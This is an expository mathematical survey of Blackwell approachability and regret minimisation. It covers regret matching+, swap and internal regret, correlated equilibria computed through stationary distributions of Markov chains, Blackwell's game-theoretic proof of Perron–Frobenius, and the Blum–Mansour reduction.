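The logarithm allows a very large number of coordinates, but the learner still has to compute with them. Swap regret, for example, has N^N coordinates for N actions, which is ten billion for 10 actions. The rate is still good, since ln(N^N) = N ln N, but storing one weight per coordinate is impractical.

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023) solve this problem in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*. Each coordinate of the vector payoff is linear in p and in ℓ, so it is a weighted sum of the products p(i)ℓ(j). The learner therefore needs only the running totals of these products, which for 10 actions form a table with 100 entries. The largest coordinate is a function of this table that behaves like a norm, except that it may differ between x and −x and may be zero for nonzero x. The learner runs an online rule on vectors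 with as many entries as the table.

This takes polynomial time per round if the largest coordinate can be computed efficiently from the table. That is possible for swap regret because the best replacement for each action can be found separately. With 10 actions, this takes 10 searches over 10 candidates instead of one search over ten billion. The resulting rate does not depend on the number of coordinates. Dann and colleagues also obtain the rate √(ln d/T) for d coordinates with an entropy-based penalty, which has a simple formula for swap regret. The learner still has to find a forcing action for the chosen direction.

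### Why 1/√T is the limit in general

No rule can guarantee average external regret that shrinks faster than 1/√T, as a random opponent shows. Suppose the learner has two actions, and in each round a fair coin decides which one pays 1 while the other pays 0. The learner's expected total payoff is T/2 whatever it does. The better action in hindsight earns T/2 plus the difference between the number of heads and T/2, which averages about 0.40√T in absolute value. The expected average regret is about 0.40/√T, while the bound for exponential weights is 0.59/√T. If there are N actions and each has its own fair coin, the expected total regret for large N and T is close to √((T ln N)/2), so the constant in the bound for exponential weights cannot be improved.

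In some approachability problems, the distance shrinks faster than the regret bound implies. In the diagonal game, it shrinks like 1/T. The reduction does not give this rate, because the regret bound has to hold for every sequence of payoffs. The rule's payoff in the diagonal game is s(p − q)/√2, and if the differences p − q were coin tosses between 1 and −1, any rule would have regret of order √T. In actual play, the learner chooses p to cancel earlier errors, so the differences do not behave like coin tosses.

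Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, prove that the gap can be as large as possible. Their learner has N ordinary actions and one spare action. Coordinate i of the vector payoff is how much more the learner would have earned by moving all the probability it placed on ordinary actions to action i. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. A learner who always plays the spare action places no probability on ordinary actions, so every payoff vector is zero and so is the approachability loss.

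The reduction turns this trivial problem into a nontrivial regret problem. The rule has to do well against every payoff vector the game can produce, including those that arise when the learner plays all the ordinary actions equally often. On these vectors alone, the rule faces the external regret problem with N actions, so its regret is at least of order √(T ln N). The optimal regret can therefore be positive while the optimal approachability loss is zero, and no constant factor relates the two.

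The spare action is a forcing action for every halfspace that comes up, so a learner who uses it loses nothing, whatever the rule does. The reduction also accepts playing the ordinary actions with probabilities θ as a forcing action, but a learner who does this can only expect the rate 1/√T. The spare action makes the example look artificial, so Dann and colleagues also modify the game slightly so that no action is perfect, and the gap can still be arbitrarily large. They prove that a lossless translation exists if the target problem is improper Φ-regret, in which the maps may lead outside the learner's action set.

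### Regret matching+

Follow the regularised leader and online gradient ascent are different rules, and each gives an approachability strategy. For external regret, the polar cone S° consists of all vectors without negative entries. The first rule gives regret matching. The second gives *regret matching+*, which Oskari Tammelin and co-authors used in 2015 to solve a version of poker. It keeps a list Q, plays each action with probability proportional to its entry in Q, and then updates

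Q ← [Q + g]₊,

so negative totals become zero after every round. A step size in front of g would only rescale Q, so the rule does not need one.

The bound √(N/T) on average regret holds here too. By the earlier proof, every entry of Q is at most √(TN). Each cumulative regret is at most its entry in Q, because resetting an entry to zero can only raise that entry. Dividing by T gives the bound.

In the earlier game of rock-paper-scissors, the regrets after the first round were (0, 1, −1), so Q was (0, 1, 0). The second round added (2, 0, 1), which gave Q = (2, 1, 1) and the mixture (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Regret matching gave (2/3, 1/3, 0) because scissors' regret of −1 from round 1 cancelled its +1 from round 2. With regret matching, an action that has done badly for a thousand rounds may need hundreds of good rounds before the learner tries it again, whereas with regret matching+ the learner can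 return to it after one.

*Solving Optimization Problems with Blackwell Approachability* (Grand-Clément and Kroer, 2023) reports that regret matching+ has been used in every practical solution of extremely large sequential games and often beats methods with better proven rates. Regret matching+ applies only to mixed actions, so the paper extends it to any compact convex set K. The extended algorithm uses the vector payoff with the extra coordinate from above, takes gradient steps on the cone generated by the points (1, y) with y in K, and has no step size to choose.

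Grand-Clément and Kroer test the method by having two copies of it play each other on matrix games, sequential games, a robust form of logistic regression and Markov decision processes (planning problems with random outcomes). On the last two, the method converges orders of magnitude faster than online mirror descent (a generalisation of gradient ascent) and follow the regularised leader with their theoretical step sizes. Tuning those step sizes narrows the gap, but the competing methods match the new one in only a few cases.

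### Using predictions

Sometimes the learner can guess the next vector payoff before it acts, for example when the opponent changes its play slowly. A predictive rule picks θ_t as if the guess v_t had already been observed. With regret matching, for instance, the learner plays in proportion to [R + v_t]₊ instead of [R]₊. Farina gives the bound

d_T ≤ (1/T) √(2(‖g_1 − v_1‖² + … + ‖g_T − v_T‖²)).

The bound depends only on the prediction errors, so the distance is zero when the predictions are perfect. Predicting v_t = 0 gives the usual bound, up to a factor of √2. A common prediction is the previous round's payoff.

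Predictions are especially useful when both players of a zero-sum game run such a rule, since each then faces an opponent that changes little. Predictive mirror descent, run directly on the mixed actions, finds optimal strategies at the rate 1/T instead of 1/√T. Predictive versions of regret matching+ do not automatically achieve this rate, because a tiny update can change the mixture completely when the entries of Q are small. For example, moving from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) switches the player from always playing the first action to always playing the second.

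### Experiments on sequential games

In a sequential game such as poker, the players move in turn and may not see everything that has happened. Each player has many decision points, each a set of situations the player cannot tell apart. The standard method, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), runs a separate regret-minimising rule at each decision point. Nearly all the well-known poker programs used CFR+, the version with regret matching+.

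In *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* (2024), Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer asked whether CFR+ is fast because of approachability or because of the split into decision points. To find out, they applied approachability to the player's whole strategy at once. They write a strategy as a vector x with an entry for every sequence of the player's own actions, and the first entry, for the empty sequence, is always 1. The algorithm keeps a vector R in the cone generated by these strategies and plays x = R/R₁, where R₁ is the first entry of R. Given the losses ℓ, it forms the vector ℓ − ⟨x,ℓ⟩a, where a is 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of R with this vector is ⟨R,ℓ⟩ − ⟨x,ℓ⟩R₁ = 0 for every ℓ, so x is a forcing action. The algorithm then takes a predictive gradient step and projects the result back onto the cone to get the next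 R.

They call this algorithm PTB+. Because x can jump when R₁ is close to zero, they also define a smooth version that keeps R₁ above a fixed positive number. The smooth version is the first method based on approachability with a proven rate of 1/T for sequential games. But the restricted set is no longer a cone, so the step size now matters:

| Algorithm | Proven rate | Step size |
|---|---|---|
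| CFR+ | 1/√T | has no effect, even if it differs between decision points |
| Predictive CFR+ | 1/√T | has no effect, even if it differs between decision points |
| PTB+ | 1/√T | has no effect if it is the same everywhere |
| Smooth PTB+ | 1/T | must be chosen |
| Predictive mirror descent | 1/T | must be chosen |

Chakrabarti and colleagues compared the algorithms on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship for about 1,000 rounds of self-play. They measured the duality gap, which is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best replies. Among the new algorithms, PTB+ was the best or close to the best in every game. It did better than its smooth version despite its weaker proven rate. But predictive CFR+ beat all the others, in some games by a wide margin. These results are for weighted averages of the strategies. For the latest strategies, no algorithm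 was consistently best, and CFR+ did not always converge.

They had expected PTB+ to match predictive CFR+, since both are predictive and based on approachability, and neither needs a step size. The result makes it unlikely that these shared features alone explain the speed of CFR+. They suggest that CFR+ is fast partly because it can use different step sizes at different decision points. Entries of x that belong to later decisions are products of many probabilities and can be very small, so a single step size does not suit every entry. Tuning a step size by hand for each decision point is not feasible in a game like their version of Goofspiel, which has 5.3 million actions. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately, because splitting the game into decision points changes more than the step sizes.

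### Gradient equilibrium

In 2026, *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* added rules for gradient equilibrium to those that can supply the direction. In each round of a gradient equilibrium problem, the learner picks a point θ_t, the opponent picks a function, and the learner sees the function's gradient at θ_t. The learner wants the average of these gradients to go to zero. For example, a forecaster might announce a temperature threshold each day and want the temperature to stay below it on 90 percent of days. With a suitable loss, the gradient is 0.1 on days when the temperature stays below the threshold and −0.9 on the other days, so the average gradient is zero when the temperature stays below the threshold on exactly 90 percent of days. A sequence of choices can achieve gradient equilibrium without achieving low regret, and vice versa.

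To solve such a problem by approachability, take the negative gradient as the vector payoff and the origin as the target. If the gradients are bounded and push back towards the origin beyond some distance h, a point far enough from the origin in direction u is a forcing action for u. The learner may not know h, but if it goes out to distance 2^t in round t, its point is too close in at most ⌈log₂ h⌉ rounds. With m such rounds, the bound for Blackwell's strategy grows by a factor of at most √(1 + 2m), which is at most 4.6 for h = 1,000.

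For the converse, suppose the target S is a cone, and let a gradient equilibrium rule pick θ_t from S°. The learner plays a forcing action and gives the rule −g_t as the gradient. Because θ_t must stay in S°, the definition of equilibrium adds to each gradient a vector n_t normal to S° at θ_t, so the average of n_t − g_t goes to zero. Each n_t lies in S, and so does their average. The average payoff therefore approaches S.

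The standard rule for gradient equilibrium is online gradient descent with a constant step size. Applied to external regret, it updates θ to [θ + ηg]₊, which is regret matching+. The equivalence therefore gives another explanation of why regret matching+ needs neither a tuned step size nor advance knowledge of T. Used in the other direction, the equivalence gives some gradient equilibrium rules whose error bounds are small when the gradients are predictable, and others whose bounds hold over every interval of time.

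### Several targets at once

In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) study problems with several vector payoffs, each with its own target, where the learner plays only one action per round. The targets may not be approachable together even if each is approachable separately. In the earlier game where the learner's two actions yield (0, 1) and (1, 0), the learner can bring either coordinate to zero but not both, because they always add up to 1.

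Their sufficient condition extends the halfspace condition. For any choice of a direction and a weight for each of the m targets, with the weights adding up to 1, the learner must have one action that satisfies the weighted average of the m halfspace inequalities, whatever the opponent does. In the example, equal weights give an average of 1/2 for every action, so the condition fails.

The algorithm uses a separate learning rule to pick the direction for each target, and exponential weights to decide how much each target counts. Targets whose inequalities have been violated more get more weight. For each target, the error is at most the average regret of its own rule plus

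L √(2 ln m/T),

where L bounds the inner products of directions and payoffs. With two targets, L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the extra term is about 0.012. One could also combine all the payoffs into one long vector, but keeping them separate allows each target to have its own distance and its own rule.

Hu and colleagues use this for *omniprediction*, where one set of probability forecasts has to work well for many different loss functions. The forecasts have to pass two kinds of statistical test, and each kind is an approachability problem. For k classes and error ε, the method needs on the order of ε^(−(k+1)) samples, compared with about ε^(−(4k+2)) in earlier work. The hard step is finding one action that works for both problems. If all the payoffs are linear in the forecasting error, the minimax theorem guarantees that such an action exists, and a linear program finds it.

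## Forcing actions that are stationary distributions

With regret matching, the learner can compute the forcing action directly from its regrets. If it also tracks its regret for not having replaced one action with another, the vector payoff has one coordinate for each pair of actions, and the learner has to solve a system of linear equations in every round. The solution is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

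### Internal and swap regret

As before, the learner plays the mixed action p_t in round t and then sees the list ℓ_t of payoffs of all N actions. For two actions i and j, let

D_T(i,j) = p_1(i)(ℓ_1(j) − ℓ_1(i)) + … + p_T(i)(ℓ_T(j) − ℓ_T(i)).

This is how much more the learner would have earned by playing j whenever it played i. The *internal regret* is the largest of these numbers. The *swap regret* allows a replacement for every action at once. It is the largest value of D_T(1,φ(1)) + … + D_T(N,φ(N)) over all maps φ from actions to actions. None of these N terms exceeds the internal regret, so the swap regret is at most N times the internal regret. For a fixed N, if the average per round of either regret tends to zero, so does the other's. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, uses this bound to treat the two together.

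External regret covers only maps that send every action to the same one, so it never exceeds swap regret, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the actions A, B and C pay (1/2, 0, 1) in odd rounds and (0, 1/2, 0) in even rounds, and the learner plays A in odd rounds and B in even ones. It earns 1/2 per round. Always playing C would have earned 1/2 per round on average, and always playing A or B only 1/4, so the external regret is zero. But if the learner had played C whenever it played A, it would have earned 1/2 more in every odd round, so its swap regret grows by 1/4 per round.

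### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists care about swap regret because of *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Imagine a mediator who draws one action for each player from a joint distribution z that everyone knows, and who tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. For a player with payoff function u, this means that for every pair of actions i and j,

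Σ_s z(i,s)(u(j,s) − u(i,s)) ≤ 0,

where s runs over the combinations of the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

The game of Chicken, an example in Stein's *Exchangeable Equilibria* (2011), shows what correlation adds. Two cyclists ride towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

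| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let a and b be the probabilities of the outcomes in the top row, and c and d those in the bottom row. A row player told to swerve expects to do at least as well by obeying if 4a + b ≥ 5a, which simplifies to b ≥ a. The other three conditions are c ≥ d, c ≥ a and b ≥ d. So z is a correlated equilibrium exactly when each of the two outcomes with one swerver is at least as likely as each of the other two. A traffic light that picks each outcome with one swerver with probability 1/2 gives each player 3 on average. Giving every outcome except the crash probability 1/3 raises this to 10/3. No lottery over Nash equilibria does as well, because the players' payoffs add up to at most 6 in each Nash equilibrium and to 20/3 here.

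If z is the average, over T rounds, of the players' joint distribution of actions, then the left-hand side of the condition above is D_T(i,j)/T, the player's average regret for not having played j instead of i. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, conclude that the distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if no player's average internal regret stays positive. The distribution may keep moving within or around that set. If every player's swap regret is at most εT, no player can gain more than ε on average by any rule for replacing the mediator's recommendations. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour gave this quantitative form in 2007, and Fujii (2023) restates it in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*.

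Players with low external regret reach only a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which a player must decide whether to obey a recommendation before hearing it. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* that this concept is weak because a recommendation can reveal something about what the others will do, which a player could exploit.

### Balancing the flows

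To bring internal regret under control by approachability, let the vector payoff have N(N − 1) coordinates, one for each ordered pair of different actions:

g(i,j) = p(i)(ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)).

The target is again the set of vectors with no positive entry, and it satisfies the response condition for the same reason as with external regret. Let R(i,j) be the total regret D_T(i,j) if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Blackwell's strategy then needs a mixed action p for which

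Σ_{i,j} R(i,j) p(i) (ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)) ≤ 0 for every ℓ.

On the left-hand side, ℓ(j) has the coefficient

α(j) = Σ_i p(i)R(i,j) − p(j) Σ_k R(j,k).

These coefficients add up to zero, because every product p(i)R(i,j) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If they are not all zero, one of them is positive, and an opponent who can choose any payoffs between 0 and 1 will give 1 to that action and 0 to the others. So p is a forcing action against such an opponent exactly when

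Σ_i p(i)R(i,j) = p(j) Σ_k R(j,k) for every j.

If p(i) is the amount of water at i and p(i)R(i,j) is the rate at which it flows from i to j, the equation requires the flow into each j to equal the flow out of it. To get a Markov chain, let μ be a positive number at least as large as every row sum of R. The chain moves from i to j ≠ i with probability Q(i,j) = R(i,j)/μ and otherwise stays at i. The balance equations then become pQ = p, so the forcing action p is a stationary distribution of Q.

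Suppose there are three actions and the positive regrets are R(1,2) = 2, R(1,3) = 1, R(2,1) = 1 and R(3,1) = 3. The balance equations are

- for action 1: p(2) + 3p(3) = 3p(1),
- for action 2: 2p(1) = p(2),
- for action 3: p(1) = 3p(3).

So p(2) is twice p(1) and p(3) is a third of it, which gives p = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). If the next payoffs are ℓ, the weighted sum of the new regrets is

0.6(ℓ(2) − ℓ(1)) + 0.3(ℓ(3) − ℓ(1)) + 0.6(ℓ(1) − ℓ(2)) + 0.3(ℓ(1) − ℓ(3)) = 0.

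Giving each action a probability proportional to the total regret pointing towards it does not produce a forcing action here. The totals are 4, 2 and 1, so the probabilities would be (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). The coefficients α would then be −1, 6/7 and 1/7, and payoffs of (0, 1, 1) would make the weighted sum 1. Action 1 has the most regret pointing towards it, but water leaves it at rate 3 per unit and leaves action 2 at rate 1, so action 2 ends up with the largest share.

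Regret matching is the case in which the regret for j does not depend on the action that j would replace. Suppose R(i,j) = λ(j) for all i, including i = j. Then the inflow to j is λ(j) and the outflow is p(j) times the sum of λ(k) over all k, so p is proportional to λ.

### Why a balanced p always exists

The minimax theorem alone shows that the equations have a solution. Consider the scalar game in which the learner picks an action i, the opponent picks an action j to which it gives payoff 1 (all others get 0), and the learner pays

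L(i,j) = R(i,j) if i ≠ j, and L(i,i) = −Σ_k R(i,k).

If the opponent mixes with probabilities ℓ and the learner plays i, the expected payment is Σ_k R(i,k)(ℓ(k) − ℓ(i)). A learner who knows ℓ can make every term zero or negative by playing an action i with the largest ℓ(i). By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a single p for which the learner pays at most zero against every j. These payments are the coefficients α(j), which add up to zero. Since none is positive, all are zero, and p is balanced.

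The argument works for every table of nonnegative numbers, so it proves that every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution. The learner can compute one by solving the game as a linear program, but in practice Gaussian elimination on the N balance equations takes fewer steps, on the order of N³.

Brouwer's theorem gives a shorter proof. The map p ↦ pQ is continuous and sends the set of mixed actions into itself, so it has a fixed point. But the theorem is more general than a linear map requires, and unlike the linear program, it does not give a way to compute p.

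Brouwer's theorem also implies the minimax theorem, and *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* presents a proof by John Nash. Each player adds to the probability of every action the positive part of its regret, which is how much more the action would earn than the current mixture, and then rescales. At a fixed point, each mixture is proportional to the positive regrets, as in regret matching, unless they are all zero. But the regrets average to zero under the player's own mixture, so some action played with positive probability has no positive regret. This contradicts proportionality, so no action has positive regret and both players are playing best replies. Using this proof to show that a stationary distribution exists would mean using Brouwer's theorem to prove the minimax theorem, and then the minimax theorem to solve linear equations.

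### The Perron–Frobenius theorem and Blackwell's proof

Textbooks usually obtain stationary distributions from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about matrices with nonnegative entries. Call such a matrix A *irreducible* if, for every i and j, some power of A has a positive entry in row i and column j. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from i to j whenever A(i,j) > 0, we can follow arrows from every index to every index. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which Ay = λy has a nonzero solution y, called an eigenvector. By the theorem, every irreducible A has a positive eigenvalue λ₀ that no other eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value. The eigenvectors for λ₀ are all multiples of a single vector, and every coordinate of that vector is positive.

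Blackwell derived the theorem from game theory in *Minimax and irreducible matrices* (1961; abstract in Celebratio Mathematica). His main result is that the game with matrix A − λ₀I, where I is the identity matrix, has value zero for exactly one number λ₀. This number is positive, each player has a unique optimal strategy in that game, and these strategies are the left and right eigenvectors of A for λ₀.

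Let v(s) be the value of the game A − sI, in which the row player maximizes the payoff. At s = 0, a row player who mixes all rows equally earns a positive amount in every column, because an irreducible matrix has no column of zeros. So v(0) > 0. If s exceeds every row sum of A, a column player who mixes all columns equally makes the payoff negative in every row, so v(s) < 0. Since v is continuous, there is a λ₀ > 0 with v(λ₀) = 0.

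Let x and y be optimal strategies of the row and column players at λ₀. Then xA ≥ λ₀x and Ay ≤ λ₀y in every coordinate.

- *No coordinate of y is zero.* If y(i) = 0, then Σ_j A(i,j)y(j) ≤ 0, so y(j) = 0 for every j to which an arrow leads from i. Following the arrows makes all of y zero, which is impossible for a list of probabilities.
- *x is a left eigenvector.* The number x(A − λ₀I)y is at least zero by the inequality for x and at most zero by the inequality for y, so it is zero. Since every y(j) is positive, every coordinate of x(A − λ₀I) must be zero, so xA = λ₀x.
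- *y is a right eigenvector.* Following the arrows backwards shows that x has no zero coordinate either, and the previous step with the roles exchanged gives Ay = λ₀y.

For s below λ₀, the strategy x gives a payoff of (λ₀ − s)x(j) > 0 in every column j, and for s above λ₀, y makes the payoff negative in every row, so the value is zero only at s = λ₀. Let μ be another eigenvalue, possibly complex, with eigenvector z, and let |z| be the vector of absolute values of z's coordinates. Then |μ||z| ≤ A|z|, and multiplying by x gives |μ| ≤ λ₀. If λ₀ had a second eigenvector that was not a multiple of y, subtracting a suitable multiple of it from y would leave a nonzero eigenvector with no negative entries and at least one zero, which the first step excludes.

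For the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 2), the value of A − sI is (4 − s)/2 for every s ≥ 0, so λ₀ = 4. The matrix A − 4I has rows (−3, 2) and (3, −2). A row player who mixes (0.5, 0.5) gets zero in both columns, and a column player who mixes (0.4, 0.6) makes the payoff zero in both rows. These mixtures are left and right eigenvectors of A with eigenvalue 4, since (0.5, 0.5)A = (2, 2) and A(0.4, 0.6) = (1.6, 2.4). The other eigenvalue is −1.

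The value of A itself is only 2, since the bottom row guarantees 2 and the right column allows no more. Cohen and Friedland (1985) proved in *The game-theoretic value and the spectral radius of a nonnegative matrix* that the value of a nonnegative matrix never exceeds its largest eigenvalue, and is strictly smaller if the matrix is irreducible and has more than one row. The inequality is strict in that case because a column player who uses the eigenvector y limits the payoff in row i to λ₀y(i), and y(i) is below 1. Here this bounds the value by 2.4.

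Let A be the transition matrix Q of a Markov chain. Its rows add up to 1, so the vector of ones is a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Since x·1 > 0, λ₀ must be 1, and the left eigenvector x is the stationary distribution. Blackwell's game Q − I is the game from the minimax proof above, up to the factor μ, because L = μ(Q − I). In this game, the learner's optimal strategy is the forcing action, and the opponent's is to choose every action equally often.

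*Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* calls a game completely mixed if every optimal strategy uses all actions, and notes that if such a game has value zero, all cofactors of its matrix have the same sign. A cofactor is, up to sign, the determinant of the matrix left after deleting one row and one column. For an irreducible chain, the cofactors on the diagonal of L are proportional to the stationary distribution. In the three-action example, they are 3, 6 and 1.

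Unlike the other two proofs, Perron–Frobenius gives a unique p with no zero entries, but it requires irreducibility, which can fail because tables of positive regrets often have many zeros. For example, if there are three actions and R(1,2) is the only positive entry, every p with p(1) = 0 is balanced. Each such p is a forcing action, so the learner may choose any of them.

### Why correlated equilibria exist

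Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so correlated equilibria exist in these games too. Nash's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem. In *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989), Hart and Schmeidler gave an elementary proof that correlated equilibria exist, using linear duality. Their result extends to some infinite games that have no Nash equilibrium.

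von Stengel, in *Correlated Equilibria*, presents the argument as a zero-sum game between a mediator and an adversary. The mediator picks one action for every player. The adversary picks one player and a pair of that player's actions, a and b. If the mediator has assigned a to this player, the adversary receives what the player would gain by switching to b, and otherwise nothing. A mixed strategy of the mediator is a distribution z over combinations of actions, and it holds the adversary to zero or less exactly when z is a correlated equilibrium.

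By the minimax theorem, the mediator only needs a reply to each mixed strategy of the adversary. Such a strategy, which von Stengel calls a deviation plan, assigns a weight y(a,b) to every possible switch of every player. Each player's weights form a table like R, and the mediator can have the player draw an action from a stationary distribution of that table, independently of the others. The inflow to each action then equals the outflow, whatever the others do, so the player gains nothing on average by following the plan.

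In Chicken, suppose the row player's plan puts weight 0.3 on switching from swerve to straight and 0.1 on the reverse, and the column player's plan puts weights 0.2 and 0.4 on the same switches. In the balanced replies, the row player swerves with probability 1/4 and the column player with probability 2/3. The adversary earns zero against these replies.

Each reply is a product distribution, in which the players act independently. The minimax theorem needs a convex set of strategies, and a mixture of two product distributions is usually not a product, so the theorem does not guarantee that a single product distribution works against all plans. The proof therefore yields a correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. Correlated equilibria are the solutions of a linear program, while finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as Fujii notes, which means it is as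 hard as finding approximate Brouwer fixed points in general.

The reply is even simpler for coarse correlated equilibria. The adversary proposes only fixed actions, regardless of the action assigned, so each player can mix in proportion to the weights of the proposals. A 2024 MIT lecture presents the whole argument for this case.

### Computing one in a large game

The linear program has one unknown for every combination of actions. With 20 players and two actions each, that is 1,048,576 unknowns, but a deviation plan has only 40 weights. In 2008 Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden turned the existence proof into an algorithm that takes advantage of the small number of weights. The algorithm needs a compact description of the game that allows quick computation of expected payoffs when the players act independently.

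As von Stengel outlines it, the algorithm searches for a deviation plan that earns the adversary at least some fixed positive amount against every combination of actions, although no such plan exists. It uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses all possible solutions in an ellipsoid, tests the center, and uses an inequality that the center violates to shrink the ellipsoid. Here the center is a deviation plan y, and the balanced reply to y holds the adversary to zero, so it gives the violated inequality without a search through a million combinations. After a number of steps polynomial in the size of the description, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The few inequalities used so far therefore cannot all hold, and by duality some mixture of the corresponding replies is a correlated equilibrium. Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2010 how to replace each reply by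 a single combination of actions.

### Learning a correlated equilibrium

In the algorithm above, one computer needs the payoffs of all players. The regret approach needs no central computer. If every player keeps its own internal regret low, the average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, even though no player knows the others' payoffs.

Foster and Vohra found the first such procedure in 1997. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' play (forecasts that agree with the observed frequencies) and plays a best reply to them. To forecast more accurately, the player must find stationary distributions of larger matrices. In a 1999 procedure by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, players also use a stationary distribution, but for a fixed setting, play comes only within some ε of equilibrium.

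Hart and Mas-Colell instead applied Blackwell's strategy to the regrets D_T(i,j), as above. The matrix is still N × N, and a player's average regrets go to zero with probability 1, whatever the other players do. Their expected size is of order 1/√T, the best possible order, as with external regret.

Hart and Mas-Colell needed the same equation that Hart and Schmeidler had used for the mediator's reply, because their project began with the mediator's game. Julia Robinson proved that fictitious play converges to optimal strategies in any zero-sum game, so in the mediator's game it leads to correlated equilibria. But the mediator chooses all the players' actions jointly, and they wanted players who choose separately.

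They also asked whether the players could do without the linear system, because it is hard to imagine people solving one before every move. In their main procedure, a player who has just played i switches to j with probability R(i,j)/(μT), where T is the number of rounds so far, and otherwise repeats i. The constant μ must be large enough that the probability of repeating i is always positive. The player takes one step of the Markov chain in each round, instead of sampling from its stationary distribution. If all players do this, the distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1.

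This works because average regrets change slowly. In a block of v rounds after round t, they change by order v/t, so the player runs almost the same chain throughout a short block. After w steps of one chain, the probabilities of the next action differ from those of the current action by order 1/√w, which makes the flows nearly balanced. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore apply the recursion from Blackwell's proof to blocks whose length grows like t^(2/5), instead of to single rounds.

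The chance of staying with the current action is essential. Suppose two players earn 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise, and each switches for certain whenever switching looks better. If they start with different actions, both switch every round, so their actions never match.

Unlike playing the stationary distribution, the procedure does not keep regrets low against an opponent who knows it. Suppose the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice between two actions, and the opponent always chooses the action the learner did not play last. If the learner's regrets went to zero, it would almost never switch, and so almost never match, which would make its regrets large. With μ = 2, the two average regrets settle near 1/3 and the learner earns about 1/6 per round, although either fixed action would have earned 1/2. The stationary distribution depends only on the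 regrets, not on the last action, so knowing the learner's last move does not help the opponent. Hart and Mas-Colell accept this limitation because they set out to describe simple behavior, not to defend against sophisticated opponents.

### One learning rule for each action

The bound from Blackwell's proof is weak for swap regret when N is large. If payoffs lie in [0,1], the squared length of the vector payoff is at most N − 1, so the average regret vector is within √((N − 1)/T) of the target. Average swap regret is the sum of one entry from each of the vector's N rows, which can be up to √N times that distance. This gives a bound of √(N(N − 1)/T) on average swap regret.

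Blum and Mansour found a better method that builds on rules for external regret. Run N copies of such a rule, one for each action. In each round:

1. Copy i proposes a mixed action, which becomes row i of a matrix Q.
2. The learner plays a stationary distribution p of Q.
3. After seeing ℓ, the learner reports the payoffs p(i)ℓ to copy i.

Since p = pQ, drawing an action from p gives the same distribution as drawing i from p and then drawing an action from copy i's proposal. The learner's expected payoff is therefore the sum of the copies' payoffs, with copy i's payoffs weighted by p(i). Copy i earns at least what any fixed action j would have earned with the same weights, minus copy i's external regret. Taking j = φ(i) and summing over i shows that the swap regret is at most the sum of the N external regrets.

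With two actions, suppose copy 1 proposes (0.7, 0.3) and copy 2 proposes (0.6, 0.4). The flows balance when 0.3p(1) = 0.6p(2), so the learner plays (2/3, 1/3). If the payoffs are then (0, 1), each copy i receives them scaled by p(i), so copy 1 receives (0, 2/3) and copy 2 receives (0, 1/3).

This sharing keeps the bound small. If copy i uses exponential weights with parameter η, its regret is at most (ln N)/η plus η/8 times the sum of the squares p_t(i)². In each round the p_t(i)² add up to at most 1 over the copies, so the total is at most (N ln N)/η + ηT/8. For the best η this gives

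average swap regret ≤ √(N ln N/(2T)).

Fujii states Blum and Mansour's bound in this form up to a constant. The table compares the guarantees after a million rounds.

| Number of actions N | External regret, exponential weights | Swap regret, Blackwell's strategy | Swap regret, Blum and Mansour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 1.0 | 0.059 |

The reduction is also an instance of the method from the previous section, in which a learning rule picks the direction. Let the set K of directions consist of all matrices whose rows are mixed actions. The largest inner product of such a matrix with the table of regrets is the swap regret, and the forcing action for the direction Q is its stationary distribution. The learner can run a separate rule for each row because the rows vary independently. If K instead consists of the probability distributions over pairs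 of different actions, the largest inner product is the internal regret. Exponential weights over the N(N − 1) pairs then bound the average internal regret by √(ln(N(N − 1))/(2T)). Gilles Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi proposed a method of this type in 2005.

### Very large numbers of actions

Blum and Mansour's method needs on the order of N ln N/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret below ε, whereas external regret needs only ln N/ε². They asked whether anyone could close this gap. According to Dagan and colleagues, the classical reductions require total computation of N³ or more.

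Dagan and colleagues closed much of this gap for fixed ε. Given a rule whose average external regret is at most ε after M rounds, their algorithm has average swap regret at most ε + 1/d after M^d rounds, for any whole number d. The number of rounds depends on the number of actions, N, only through M. The algorithm takes time of order N per round on average, which is too little to solve an N × N linear system, so it cannot rely on stationary distributions.

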